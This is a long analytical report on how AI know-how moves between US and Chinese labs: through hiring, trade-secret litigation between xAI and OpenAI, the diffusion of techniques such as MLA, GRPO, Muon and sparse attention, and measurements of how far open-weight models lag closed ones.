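Some researchers have moved directly from US frontier labs to Chinese companies. Yao Shunyu, also known as Vinces Yao, joined OpenAI in June 2024 after finishing his doctorate. OpenAI released its o3 reasoning model and a ChatGPT agent while he was there. In December 2025 Tencent, the company behind the messaging app WeChat, made him its chief AI scientist, according to Caixin Global's *Tencent Bets Its AI Future on 28-Year-Old From OpenAI* (2026). In July 2026 a source at Tencent said that another former OpenAI researcher,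 Tian Yonglong, had joined to work on models that handle images and text (Zheng, 2026, *China's Tencent Hires Second Former OpenAI Researcher to LLM Department, Source Says*). In early 2025 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, hired Wu Yonghui, a senior Google researcher, to lead its basic AI research. Nothing in the reports of these moves suggests that any of the three took confidential files.

Fifteen percent of GPT-5's 483 contributors is about 72 people. If one in ten of them left for China over six years, as in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample, that would be about seven people, or slightly more than one a year from a single company. This rough estimate could be too low if younger staff are more likely to leave, or too high because some contributors were not researchers and some of those who left would not join an AI lab. It also leaves out people without Chinese degrees, who can take jobs in China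 too.

Seven is more than the three agents per company that would be enough to support Jacob Coxon's claim about Chinese spies. A new employee is also much more useful to a Chinese lab than an agent abroad, because he can sit with its engineers and work out why a training run is failing. But he stops getting inside information the day he leaves his old company. When Chinese models are only months behind, someone who left OpenAI a year ago knows little about its next model, while an agent still there can keep reporting.

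China's government also worries about what its researchers might take abroad. In May 2026 it was restricting overseas travel for AI officials at Alibaba and DeepSeek, under rules similar to those for academics and nuclear scientists, according to Semafor's *China's AI talent war heats up*. Semafor noted that the restrictions could make it harder for Chinese companies to keep their best engineers. They also make it harder for Chinese researchers to pick up ideas lawfully at foreign conferences.

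### Where DeepSeek's researchers trained

DeepSeek does not appear to have depended heavily on people who had worked at American labs. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) used OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research publications, to look up the 223 people credited on the company's first five papers, and found past employers or universities for 201. Of these, 111 (55 percent) had only ever been at Chinese institutions. Another 49 (24 percent) had some connection with a US institution, though for 31 of them it lasted just one year.

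The Hoover Institution, where Zegart works, published an update in June 2026 that covered seven papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5 percent) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions, almost the same share as before. Eighty (about 30 percent) had a US connection. Most of the 80 are now in China, and they are the most cited group among DeepSeek's authors. How long people had spent in the United States did not predict whether they went home.

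Zegart and Johnston describe the returns as a one-way transfer of knowledge to China. Their list of US institutions shows that the knowledge came mostly from universities. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list, and Google appears once, as the current employer of one DeepSeek author. If that record is correct, the person more likely left DeepSeek for Google than the reverse. But the affiliations come from OpenAlex, which takes them from published work, so the list would miss an engineer who spent two years at OpenAI without publishing.

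The catalogue also contains errors about individuals. It lists links between DeepSeek's authors and Pfizer, a children's hospital and a cancer centre, probably because its software has combined the records of different scientists with the same name. Such errors tend to add foreign affiliations, so the share who never left China may be higher than 55 percent. That would fit The Economist's finding that none of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model had a degree from outside China. The percentages also include people who weren't researchers. On the paper for DeepSeek's V3 model, for example, 30 of the 197 authors labelled data and 17 worked in business or compliance.

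DeepSeek seems able to do most of its research with people who trained in China, so its staff's ability can be explained without spying or hiring from American labs. The study can't rule out that they also received stolen research, because a spy at OpenAI would not be listed as an author on a DeepSeek paper.

### xAI's attempt to prove that secrets moved

Two American companies, xAI and OpenAI, have been in dispute over whether departing staff took secrets with them. Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the Grok models, says eight engineers and executives left for OpenAI in quick succession in the summer of 2025. It accuses one engineer, Xuechen Li, of uploading Grok's entire source code to a personal cloud account, and another, Jimmy Fraiture, of copying code to his own device. Li denies wrongdoing, according to The American Bazaar's *Judge dismisses Musk’s xAI lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI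 says that before Fraiture started work there, he deleted what he had downloaded.

xAI sued Li first. In September 2025 it won a temporary order that barred him from working at OpenAI until xAI had confirmed the deletion of its files. OpenAI withdrew its job offer. Li's court filings describe FBI searches of his home, car and hotel room, and say that he is the subject of a criminal investigation, which is not a charge.

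The order protected xAI but weakened its next case, a lawsuit against OpenAI filed that September. Li had never started work at OpenAI, so xAI could hardly argue that OpenAI had used whatever he took. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the lawsuit on 24 February 2026 but allowed xAI to try again. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, as quoted by NC Lawyers Weekly (2026). xAI had pointed out that several people left at about the same time, communicated with the same OpenAI recruiter through the encrypted app Signal, and downloaded files while negotiating their new jobs. Lin did not think this was enough to infer that OpenAI had encouraged any theft.

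Judge Lin dismissed xAI's amended complaint on 15 June. xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to misappropriate secrets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reported that Lin distinguished asking a new hire to talk about past work from encouraging theft, and that this time she did not let xAI amend its claims. xAI has appealed, arguing in its opening brief in August that Lin had misapplied the federal trade secrets law and set an "impossibly high" standard, according to MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026).

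OpenAI has asked for its legal fees from xAI and now faces a lawsuit from Apple that also raises the question of when aggressive hiring becomes theft, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*.

Lin's rulings do not establish that the engineers took nothing. At this stage a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would amount to a valid claim. xAI lost before discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents. To reach discovery, it needed facts about OpenAI's conduct that OpenAI was most likely to have.

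Tishler thinks xAI would then have faced a harder problem, because even the companies that build large models don't fully understand how they work. It may be impossible to trace a model's ability to one stolen file from the weights alone, but a court wouldn't have to rely on them. If a lab had used stolen code or a stolen data recipe, its own code, experiment records and internal messages would probably show it. The main obstacle is getting access to those, which would be harder with a lab in China, where an American judge has little power to make anyone produce documents.

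Courts can sometimes infer from a company's product that it used a rival's trade secrets. WeRide, a self-driving car company, sued former executives who had started a competitor, AllRide. An expert for WeRide said AllRide could not have independently developed the driving abilities it demonstrated ten weeks after one of the executives left. AllRide had also put its radar at the front centre of the roof, as WeRide did but most competitors did not. In 2019 a judge found this evidence persuasive enough to grant a preliminary injunction, a temporary order before any trial. In another case, the evidence included identical bugs in two design programs. Comparable evidence against an AI lab would be harder to find because many labs improve quickly at the same time.

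### Conversations and suppliers

People also exchange know-how without changing jobs. Epoch AI lists gossip among researchers as one way that methods spread from richer labs to poorer ones. The economist Eric von Hippel found in *Cooperation between Rivals* (1987) that engineers at most of the American steel mills he studied routinely swapped proprietary know-how with competitors. He argued that such exchanges make sense for information that is useful but not decisive, since an engineer who helps a rival can ask for help later. If AI researchers behave the same way, gossip should spread practical tips and news of failed experiments more readily than the central method behind a new model.

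Casual conversation can be unlawful. A researcher who describes an unpublished method to a friend at a Chinese lab over dinner has probably broken a confidentiality agreement and may have disclosed a trade secret. If nobody asked for the information on a government's behalf or paid for it, the disclosure isn't spying in the usual sense, but the friend's employer still benefits.

Suppliers are another possible link between American and Chinese labs. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* relays stories its author heard in Beijing in early 2026. In the example given, a frontier lab pays a vendor about $10 million for expertly labelled training examples and gets one or two months of exclusive use. Chinese labs such as Zhipu and MiniMax can then buy part of the same set for $1 million or $2 million. If these unverified anecdotes are right, a Chinese model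 could acquire some of the same strengths as an American one because both companies bought from the same vendor.

### Telling a new hire from a spy

Hiring, gossip and shared suppliers could account for much of what people call infiltration. They are a good explanation for a Chinese lab knowing which research directions look promising, how to organise a large training run and which experiments to skip, but a poor one for it having a competitor's source code or the data recipe for a model still in training. Nobody has measured how much know-how moves lawfully and how much unlawfully. But most of the public evidence about Chinese labs is of general know-how rather than code or data recipes, so ordinary movement of people should be the default explanation.

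If Tencent adopted a method developed at OpenAI, the date of its development would be a clue to how Tencent got it. If OpenAI developed the method while Yao worked there, hiring him would be the obvious explanation. If OpenAI invented it six months after he left and never hinted at it in public, someone still at OpenAI would be a likelier source, although Tencent's researchers might also have found it themselves. Independent discovery would be less plausible if the two versions shared a bug or an arbitrary setting that two teams would be unlikely to choose separately.

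A researcher's conduct is usually better evidence of theft than their choice of new employer. Ding removed the labels from Google's documents, hid a second job and had someone else scan his badge, whereas Tencent's hiring of Yao was public. But a public move can also hide a theft, as South Korean prosecutors allege happened when Samsung engineers went to the chipmaker CXMT. A careful spy might copy nothing and instead memorise a method, then pass on the same information as a friend who mentions it over dinner. To tell the two apart, investigators would need evidence of instructions, payment or threats, which they are more likely to find in messages and bank records than in a finished AI model.

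## How fast do published techniques spread through open-weight models?

Published techniques typically take between four and fourteen months to get from one lab's paper into another lab's model, though a few have taken about two years. They spread in both directions between US and Chinese labs, and often from one Chinese company to another. Open-weight releases speed this up, because a rival can study the finished model as well as the paper. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Sebastian Raschka, 2026) describes ten such releases between 27 January and 17 February 2026, eight of them from Chinese companies.

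### What a release reveals

Software can't run a model without a description of how its weights are arranged, so developers publish the weights with a configuration file and usually the code for running the model. The configuration file gives the number of layers, their sizes and the type of each one. After Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, outsiders could see from this file that the model had 93 layers, 69 of one type and 24 of another (*The Capability Convergence Hypothesis*, 2026). Another developer previewed a model with 2.4 trillion weights that month but didn't release it, so outsiders couldn't tell what type of layers it had.

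Finished weights don't show which data a company used or how it adjusted the weights during training. For that, outsiders depend on technical reports, which vary in detail. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) is one of the more detailed. It gives the main layer sizes, the learning rate at each stage of pretraining and the amount of text the model processed at each step, but it describes the data in only a few sentences. DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words). Compared with the data for its previous model, these included a larger share of mathematics and programming, more languages and less repetition. The report doesn't list the sources or proportions, which make up most of a data recipe.

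The same report gives the widely quoted cost of training the model, $5.576 million. DeepSeek assumed a price of $2 an hour for each chip and left out the cost of its earlier research and experiments. A lab that copies the final settings avoids some of that research spending, but it doesn't learn what else DeepSeek tried.

Some developers do publish experiments that went badly. Zhipu AI, a Beijing company also known as Z.ai, tested several ways of handling long texts with less computation for its GLM-5 model. In the simplest, every other layer could use only the most recent part of the text. *GLM-5* (GLM-5 Team, 2026) reports that this lowered a small model's score from 75 to 45 on a test with texts of 128,000 tokens, so other labs can now skip that experiment.

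Moonshot was even more open about K3. *Kimi K3*, an outside user's inventory of the release, covers a long list of software components, each with its own licence, and a technical report that describes the training stages. A competitor trying to reproduce K3 would still have to collect its own data.

### Multi-head latent attention

Every time a language model writes a token, it compares its current position with all the earlier tokens. For each earlier token it stores a key, which it uses to calculate how relevant that token is, and a value, which holds the information it can take from that token. Each layer has many "heads" that make their own comparisons, with their own keys and values. All the keys and values have to stay in the memory of expensive chips while the model works.

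DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention (MLA) with its V2 model in May 2024 to reduce this store. DeepSeek-V3, which also uses it, has 128 heads, and each needs a key of 128 numbers and a value of 128 numbers. Storing them all would take 128 × 128 × 2 = 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. MLA stores a compressed version and rebuilds the rest when the model needs it:

- c = W_down × h, where h is the layer's representation of the token and c has only 512 numbers
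- keys = W_key × c
- values = W_value × c

The three W's are matrices that the model learns in training. The model also stores 64 numbers that encode the token's position, so the total is 512 + 64 = 576, about 57 times fewer than 32,768. Over 61 layers, at two bytes per number, a text of 128,000 tokens takes up about 9 gigabytes instead of 512.

This comparison overstates MLA's practical benefit, because few developers would have stored all 32,768 numbers anyway. In 2023 Google researchers published grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one key and one value. The version that Zhipu tested stores 2,048 numbers per token, 3.6 times as many as MLA. That saving is still valuable to a company with too few chips.

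Moonshot was an early adopter. In February 2025, nine months after DeepSeek-V2, it released a small model called Moonlight. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* describes Moonlight's architecture as similar to DeepSeek-V3's. The Kimi K2 model, which has a trillion weights, followed in July 2025. Moonshot reduced the number of heads so that long texts would take less computation, but it seems to have kept DeepSeek's other dimensions. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists the storage for a later model in the series as 68.6 kibibytes per token, which matches 61 layers of 576 two-byte numbers.

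Zhipu adopted MLA only with GLM-5 in February 2026, 21 months after DeepSeek-V2. In Zhipu's first tests, MLA scored 33.5 on a programming benchmark, compared with 38.5 for grouped-query attention. Zhipu used a different optimiser from DeepSeek's, and had to change how that optimiser treated the separate heads. It also cut the number of heads by a third, because DeepSeek had chosen the number to suit Nvidia's H800 chip. The GLM-5 Team concluded that the repaired MLA matched grouped-query attention, though it still scored slightly lower on three of the four tests.

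In *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, Raschka counted 24 models with MLA or a close relative among the 101 in his gallery, and 65 with grouped-query attention or something like it. The 24 come from nine developers, including Mistral in France, Sarvam in India and Motif in South Korea, but none in the United States. The gallery has since gained at least one American example, AMD's Instella-MoE, which came out in July 2026, 26 months after DeepSeek-V2. MLA has therefore spread widely, but most developers have stayed with Google's older grouped-query attention.

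### Group relative policy optimisation

DeepSeek published group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) in its DeepSeekMath paper in February 2024. Developers use it in post-training for tasks that software can score. It is a variation on proximal policy optimisation, which the American company OpenAI published in 2017. OpenAI's method normally needs a second large model to predict how well the first will do, so that training can reward answers that score higher than predicted. GRPO does without the second model by having the first answer the same question several times and comparing its answers with one another.

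The advantage of answer i, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group, is:

A_i = (R_i − mean of all rewards) / (standard deviation of all rewards)

R_i is the reward for that answer. Suppose a model answers a mathematics problem four times and only the first answer is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25, and their standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.433. The right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong answer has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58.

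Training then makes the tokens in the right answer more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. To prevent sudden jumps, the formula limits the credit for any one change. In GLM-5's training, the credit stops growing once a token in a good answer has become 28 percent more likely than before, or a token in a bad answer has become 20 percent less likely.

If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, so the choice of questions matters a great deal. Zhipu used groups of 32 answers, in which a single right answer has an advantage of about +5.6 and therefore a large effect. It looked for problems that its previous model seldom solved but that stronger models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, could. An outsider can copy the formula in an afternoon, but finding thousands of suitable problems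 takes much longer.

Alibaba's Qwen team used GRPO in Qwen2.5-Math in September 2024, seven months after DeepSeek published it. Interest grew much faster after January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model trained with the method. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, switched from OpenAI's older method to GRPO for its Tülu 3.1 model in February 2025. Researchers also wrote guides for people who hadn't followed DeepSeek's papers. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) came out in March. *DeepSeek* (2025), which presents GRPO and MLA as two of the company's four key algorithms, followed in July. By July 2026 the American company Cisco was using GRPO to train a small model to find software vulnerabilities.

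### The Muon optimiser

An optimiser is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights. The usual one, AdamW, calculates a separate step size for every weight. Muon treats a whole matrix of weights together. It adds up the recent corrections to the matrix and factors the result into U × S × V^T, where U and V describe directions and S gives the correction's strength in each. It discards S and uses U × V^T. If the corrections had strengths of 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a plain update would move the weights a hundred times as far in the first direction, whereas Muon moves them equally far in both. Exact factoring is slow, so the software approximates U × V^T with a few rounds of matrix multiplication.

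Keller Jordan, an American researcher, published the code for the Muon optimiser in October 2024 and a longer explanation in December. The code's public page, *Muon* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024), advertises over 30 percent better sample efficiency, meaning that a model learns more from each example, for under 3 percent more running time. Jordan had developed Muon in an open contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to varunneal, a blogger who writes about the contest, the record later fell from 45 minutes to about 2.2 minutes as people kept refining the optimiser. Jordan later joined OpenAI, and if he had invented Muon there, it might well have become an algorithmic secret.

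The contest model had only 124 million weights. Jordan had also reported gains on models with up to 1.5 billion, but nobody had shown publicly that Muon would work in a much larger training run. Moonshot did so in February 2025, four months after Jordan's first code appeared, with a model called Moonlight. It had 16 billion weights, of which it used 3 billion for each token, and Moonshot trained it on 5.7 trillion tokens. *MuonAll* (2025) explains that two changes made this possible. Moonshot added weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step to keep them from growing too large, and it adjusted the size of the updates to each matrix.

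At a trillion weights, another problem appeared with Muon: the attention scores, which the model computes when it compares tokens, sometimes grew out of control. This happened less often with AdamW. For Kimi K2, Moonshot AI therefore added a step that scales down an attention head's query and key matrices whenever its scores get too high. It called the combination of Muon and this step MuonClip, and used it to pre-train K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens.

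Muon then returned to the United States with Moonshot's improvements. In April 2025, two months after Moonlight, Microsoft researchers examined Moonshot's result in *Dion* (2025). They estimated that on a model the size of Meta's largest Llama 3, with 405 billion weights, the existing software would make many chips repeat the same calculations, and they proposed an alternative. By March 2026, Nvidia's widely used training software had built-in support for both Muon and MuonClip, according to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026). In July, *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reported that Muon matched or beat AdamW on two designs related to Nvidia's own models, the larger with 72 billion weights. Arcee, a small American developer, trained its Trinity Large model with Muon, and the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) cites both Jordan's code and Kimi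 K2.

Moonshot's success was partly luck, according to *Dion3* (2026). Older versions of common training software happened to store a model's weights in a way that suited Muon, but newer versions don't. Moonshot's models also consist mostly of small matrices, which take little computation to process, and its way of dividing work between chips spread Muon's calculations across them with little extra communication. A lab with a different design could follow Moonshot's paper exactly and find that Muon runs much more slowly. Moonshot may not have known which of its habits mattered, like the laser builders who never wrote down the length of a wire.

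### DeepSeek Sparse Attention

MLA reduces the memory needed to store each earlier token, but the model still has to compare every new token with all of them. In September 2025 DeepSeek released an experimental model, V3.2-Exp, that avoids most of this work through a method called DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA). A small component called the lightning indexer gives each earlier token a rough score, and the main part of the layer then uses only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, or 1.6 percent of a 128,000-token text. The indexer still has to process every earlier token, but this takes little computation. DSA reportedly more than halved the cost of training and running the model on long texts.

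Zhipu used DSA in GLM-5 five months later. Zhipu could do this so quickly partly because DeepSeek had shown how to add the method to a finished model. Zhipu first trained the indexer alone for 1,000 steps, then trained the whole model on 20 billion tokens to adapt it to using only the tokens the indexer selected. DeepSeek had used 943.7 billion tokens for the same purpose, 47 times as many. On four tests with long texts, the converted GLM-5 scored higher than the original on two, the same on one and lower on one.

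Converting GLM-5 to DSA took little compute, but Zhipu used much more on tests before choosing it. Zhipu trained four alternatives to DSA on 190 billion tokens each, using a model with 9 billion weights. If compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens multiplied by the number of weights in use, those tests took about eight times as much compute as the conversion. They illustrate why Epoch AI found that Zhipu spends more on experiments than on final training runs, even though it borrows so much from other labs.

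Zhipu also ran into a problem that nobody could have found by reading about the method. When it began reinforcement learning, performance collapsed within a few steps. The fast routine that picked the top 2,048 tokens could pick slightly different ones for the same text, so the model in training did not quite match the copy that was producing the answers. Zhipu switched to a slower routine that always gives the same result, and it published this fix so later adopters can avoid the problem.

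Many labs soon adopted DSA. *Average-Case Lower Bounds For Sparse-Attention LLMs* (Youlong Ding, November 2026) dates Tencent's adoption to August 2026 and Moonshot's to October. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* explains that Moonshot replaced the 24 MLA layers of Kimi K3 with DSA layers, rather than training a new model from scratch, and released the result as K3.1 Pro. Mistral released a trillion-weight model with a modified DSA on 29 October, and Baidu used DSA in its ERNIE 5.5 Flash a week later. Alibaba and MiniMax took the general idea but wrote their own versions, which select small blocks of tokens.

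Labs also combine techniques borrowed from different labs. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) describes how Tencent added DSA to a model that handles images and text. The researchers followed DeepSeek's two-step recipe, but only in the last stage of training, when the texts are longest. They took that timing from an Alibaba model released in late August, less than three months earlier.

A technique can become popular without being good. Youlong Ding suspects that sparse attention is one reason open-weight models have recently slipped further behind closed ones. He proved that a model that attends to only a few tokens per layer can fail at tasks that require combining information from the whole text to determine which tokens to attend to next. On random examples, a two-layer model with full attention gets every answer right, while a two-layer sparse model does barely better than guessing.

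The result is a weak explanation for the gap. The same paper shows how a sparse model with more layers can do the task perfectly. At 2,048 tokens per layer, three layers are enough for inputs of up to about four million tokens, and GLM-5.2 has 78 layers. The timing also fits poorly. He dates the slowdown to mid-2026, but Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot only began using sparse attention between August and October, and Kimi K3, which reached the frontier in July, didn't use it.

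### The newest cases, and American models built on Chinese ones

Moonshot's Kimi K3 combines methods from the US and China. Like many large models, it consists mostly of small subnetworks called experts and uses only a few of them for each token. In December 2025 Nvidia described a more efficient version of this design, LatentMoE, which compresses the token's representation before passing it to the experts. Moonshot used a variant in K3 seven months later. K3 also uses Per-Head Muon, a version of the Muon optimiser that, judging by its name, treats each attention head separately. Zhipu had published that idea with GLM-5 five months before K3, though Moonshot may have arrived at it independently.

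Other developers also adopted two of Moonshot's own inventions. One is Kimi Delta Attention, which Moonshot published in October 2025 and uses in most of K3's layers. It replaces the growing store of keys and values with a memory of fixed size. On 22 July 2026, the South Korean company Upstage released a model that uses it. This was five days before K3's weights came out, so Upstage must have worked from Moonshot's earlier publications. Ant Group released a model with it in early August, and Zhipu did so later that month.

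The other invention is attention residuals. In most models, each layer adds its output to a running total, and the next layer receives only the total. With attention residuals, a layer can draw selectively on earlier layers. Moonshot's paper on the method, which *Depth Memory* (2026) cites, came out in March 2026. By 12 November the method was in a model with 594 billion weights. That model apparently came from Thinking Machines Lab, an American company whose Inkling models have the same vocabulary size and the same unusual way of recording positions.

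American companies also build directly on Chinese weights, which is much quicker than copying a method. Fireworks, a Californian company that runs open models for customers, released a version of Moonshot's Kimi K3 that reasons more briefly before answering. It came out on 23 September 2026, 58 days after K3's weights. Nous Research, another American developer, released its own version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B twelve weeks after the original. Both companies started with the original model's abilities and changed the parts they cared about, without having to work out how Moonshot or Alibaba had trained it.

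Many large American companies want the supply of open models to continue. In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and 21 others signed an open letter urging Congress not to restrict open models prematurely, according to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. Nvidia has a commercial interest in open models because it profits when more people run models on its chips. The supply also depends on decisions in China. Baidu abandoned its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek's success with R1, as Epoch AI notes, while Alibaba had recently shown signs of moving toward closed models.

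### How long adoption took

The table counts whole months from first publication to the other developer's release.

| Technique and first publication | Later user | Lag in months | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLA: DeepSeek, May 2024 | Moonshot's Moonlight, February 2025 | 9 | Within China |
| MLA | Moonshot's Kimi K2, July 2025 | 14 | Within China |
| MLA | Zhipu's GLM-5, February 2026 | 21 | Within China |
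| MLA | AMD's Instella-MoE, July 2026 | 26 | China to US |
| GRPO: DeepSeek, February 2024 | Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math, September 2024 | 7 | Within China |
| GRPO | Allen Institute's Tülu 3.1, February 2025 | 12 | China to US |
| Muon: Keller Jordan, October 2024 | Moonshot's Moonlight, February 2025 | 4 | US to China |
| Muon | Zhipu's GLM-4.5, July 2025 | 9 | US to China |
| MuonClip: Moonshot, July 2025 | Nvidia's training software, March 2026 | 8 | China to US |
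| DSA: DeepSeek, September 2025 | Zhipu's GLM-5, February 2026 | 5 | Within China |
| DSA | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | 13 | Within China |
| DSA | Mistral's trillion-weight model, October 2026 | 13 | China to France |
| Kimi Delta Attention: Moonshot, October 2025 | Upstage's Solar Open 2, July 2026 | 9 | China to South Korea |
| LatentMoE: Nvidia, December 2025 | Moonshot's Kimi K3, July 2026 | 7 | US to China |
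| Attention residuals: Moonshot, March 2026 | Probably Thinking Machines Lab, November 2026 | 8 | China to US |

The median delay is nine months. Anyone can read a paper on the day it comes out, so much of that time goes on testing and training, or on waiting until someone else shows that the method works at scale. The work is easier because most models are built alike, so developers can often replace one part and leave the rest alone. Raschka notes in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* that recent models are still structurally similar to GPT-2 from 2019.

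Zhipu had free access to DeepSeek's paper, weights and running code, and still needed five months to release a model with DSA. A lab working from a spy's description would usually have less information.

There doesn't seem to be any systematic study of how long labs take to adopt each other's techniques. The table lists selected successes, so an average based on it would leave out methods that other labs ignored or tried and rejected. For example, Raschka found compressed convolutional attention in only one of his 101 models, from the American developer Zyphra. His count is the closest thing to a survey, but it covers only methods that are visible in a model's architecture. Muon and GRPO are training methods that don't change the architecture, so outsiders know a company used them only if it says so.

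The dates are also better evidence of Chinese borrowing than of American borrowing. Chinese labs publish their designs and usually cite their sources. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could have started using MLA or DSA in their closed models within weeks of publication without outsiders knowing. The 26 months it took for MLA to appear in AMD's model may therefore be a poor measure of how quickly the leading American labs learn from Chinese research.

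## How far behind are open-weight models, and does the lag point to leaks?

The best open-weight models are between two and eight months behind the best closed ones, depending on which abilities people test and how they measure the lag. The lag is also circumstantial evidence about spying, because a lab needs months to copy a method and train a model with it. A very short lag might mean that the lab started before the method was public.

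### How to compute a lag

Capability lag is the time between one model reaching a score and a later model from another group matching it. Calculating it requires test scores, release dates and a rule for deciding when two models are level. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used an index that puts models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, he counted back from the day its weights were released to the first day a closed model with an equal or higher score was publicly available.

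Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier, on 1 September. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the leading US open-weight model, scored 323, a level that Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days before 3 December. The best US open-weight model was therefore about three months behind the best Chinese one.

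The lag is shortest on the day an open-weight model is released, then grows by a day each day until a better one comes out. Raschka's release-day figures for earlier models include 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. On this index, K3 was level with GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released 95 days earlier, on 23 April 2026, although Axios put K3 at the level of the frontier models in August.

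The lag also depends on the end date. Moonshot had launched its upgraded model by 27 October, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026), so the company was at most 56 days behind. That earlier date is better for judging how quickly Moonshot caught up, while the 64-day figure is right for somebody who wants to download the model.

### Why the measures disagree

Epoch AI calculated that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the open-weight model with the highest score on its general index and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To test significance, it recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat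 the closed one in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. If it had required a higher score outright, the average would have been six months.

The measured lag for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, depends heavily on the rule used. K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 on 18 November. By Raschka's rule, K2.6 was 153 days behind, because Gemini 3 Pro was the first closed model to pass its score. Counting from the release of GPT-5, the last frontier model that K2.6 had beaten, gives 256 days. The uncertainty range for K2.6's score ran from 148.4 to 159.3, which is why a rule that allows for uncertainty gives shorter lags.

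In October 2025, Epoch AI found an average lag of three months. That average covered almost three years, whereas the newer one covers five months, so the increase from three months to four may not be a trend.

The lag also varies by ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a separate index for cyber capabilities, on which Zhipu's GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. On a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, open-weight models were about seven months behind.

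The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Zhipu's open-weight model GLM-5.2 lagged further behind on a long hacking task than on short ones. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older than GLM-5.2. AISI then gave it a simulated company network to break into, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, getting about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older than GLM-5.2.

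AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. The step count also doesn't show whether a model stalled because it lacked a particular hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going. Even so, AISI thinks the lag has narrowed, because its internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 had put them six to ten months behind.

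In May the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier overall. GLM-5.2 came out less than two months later, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives a smaller gap. It found the model's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6. The British testers also matched GLM-5.2 with that closed model in hacking. But CAISI found a shorter lag in cyber than overall, while Epoch AI's two indexes show the reverse, so it isn't safe to say that open-weight models are especially far behind in hacking.

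Some results can't be converted into a lag in months. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent when the two governments tested its hacking ability together in July, compared with an average of 76.2 percent for the top US models. Converting that large gap into months would require knowing when a closed model first scored 32 percent. Scores and dates can also give different impressions of the same gap. Epoch AI's four-month lag corresponded to 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

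Lyptus Research used 291 hacking tasks to measure how long a task AI models can complete, based on the time a human would need. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that open models were about 5.7 months behind. The task length that the best models could handle had also been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, so open models could handle tasks about half as long.

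Results for Kimi K3.1 Pro vary in the same way. Raschka estimated that it was 64 days behind on general ability. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that it did about as well on three new simulated networks as an Anthropic model from June, which is about five months older than K3.1 Pro's weights.

| Who measured | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
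|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | Average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
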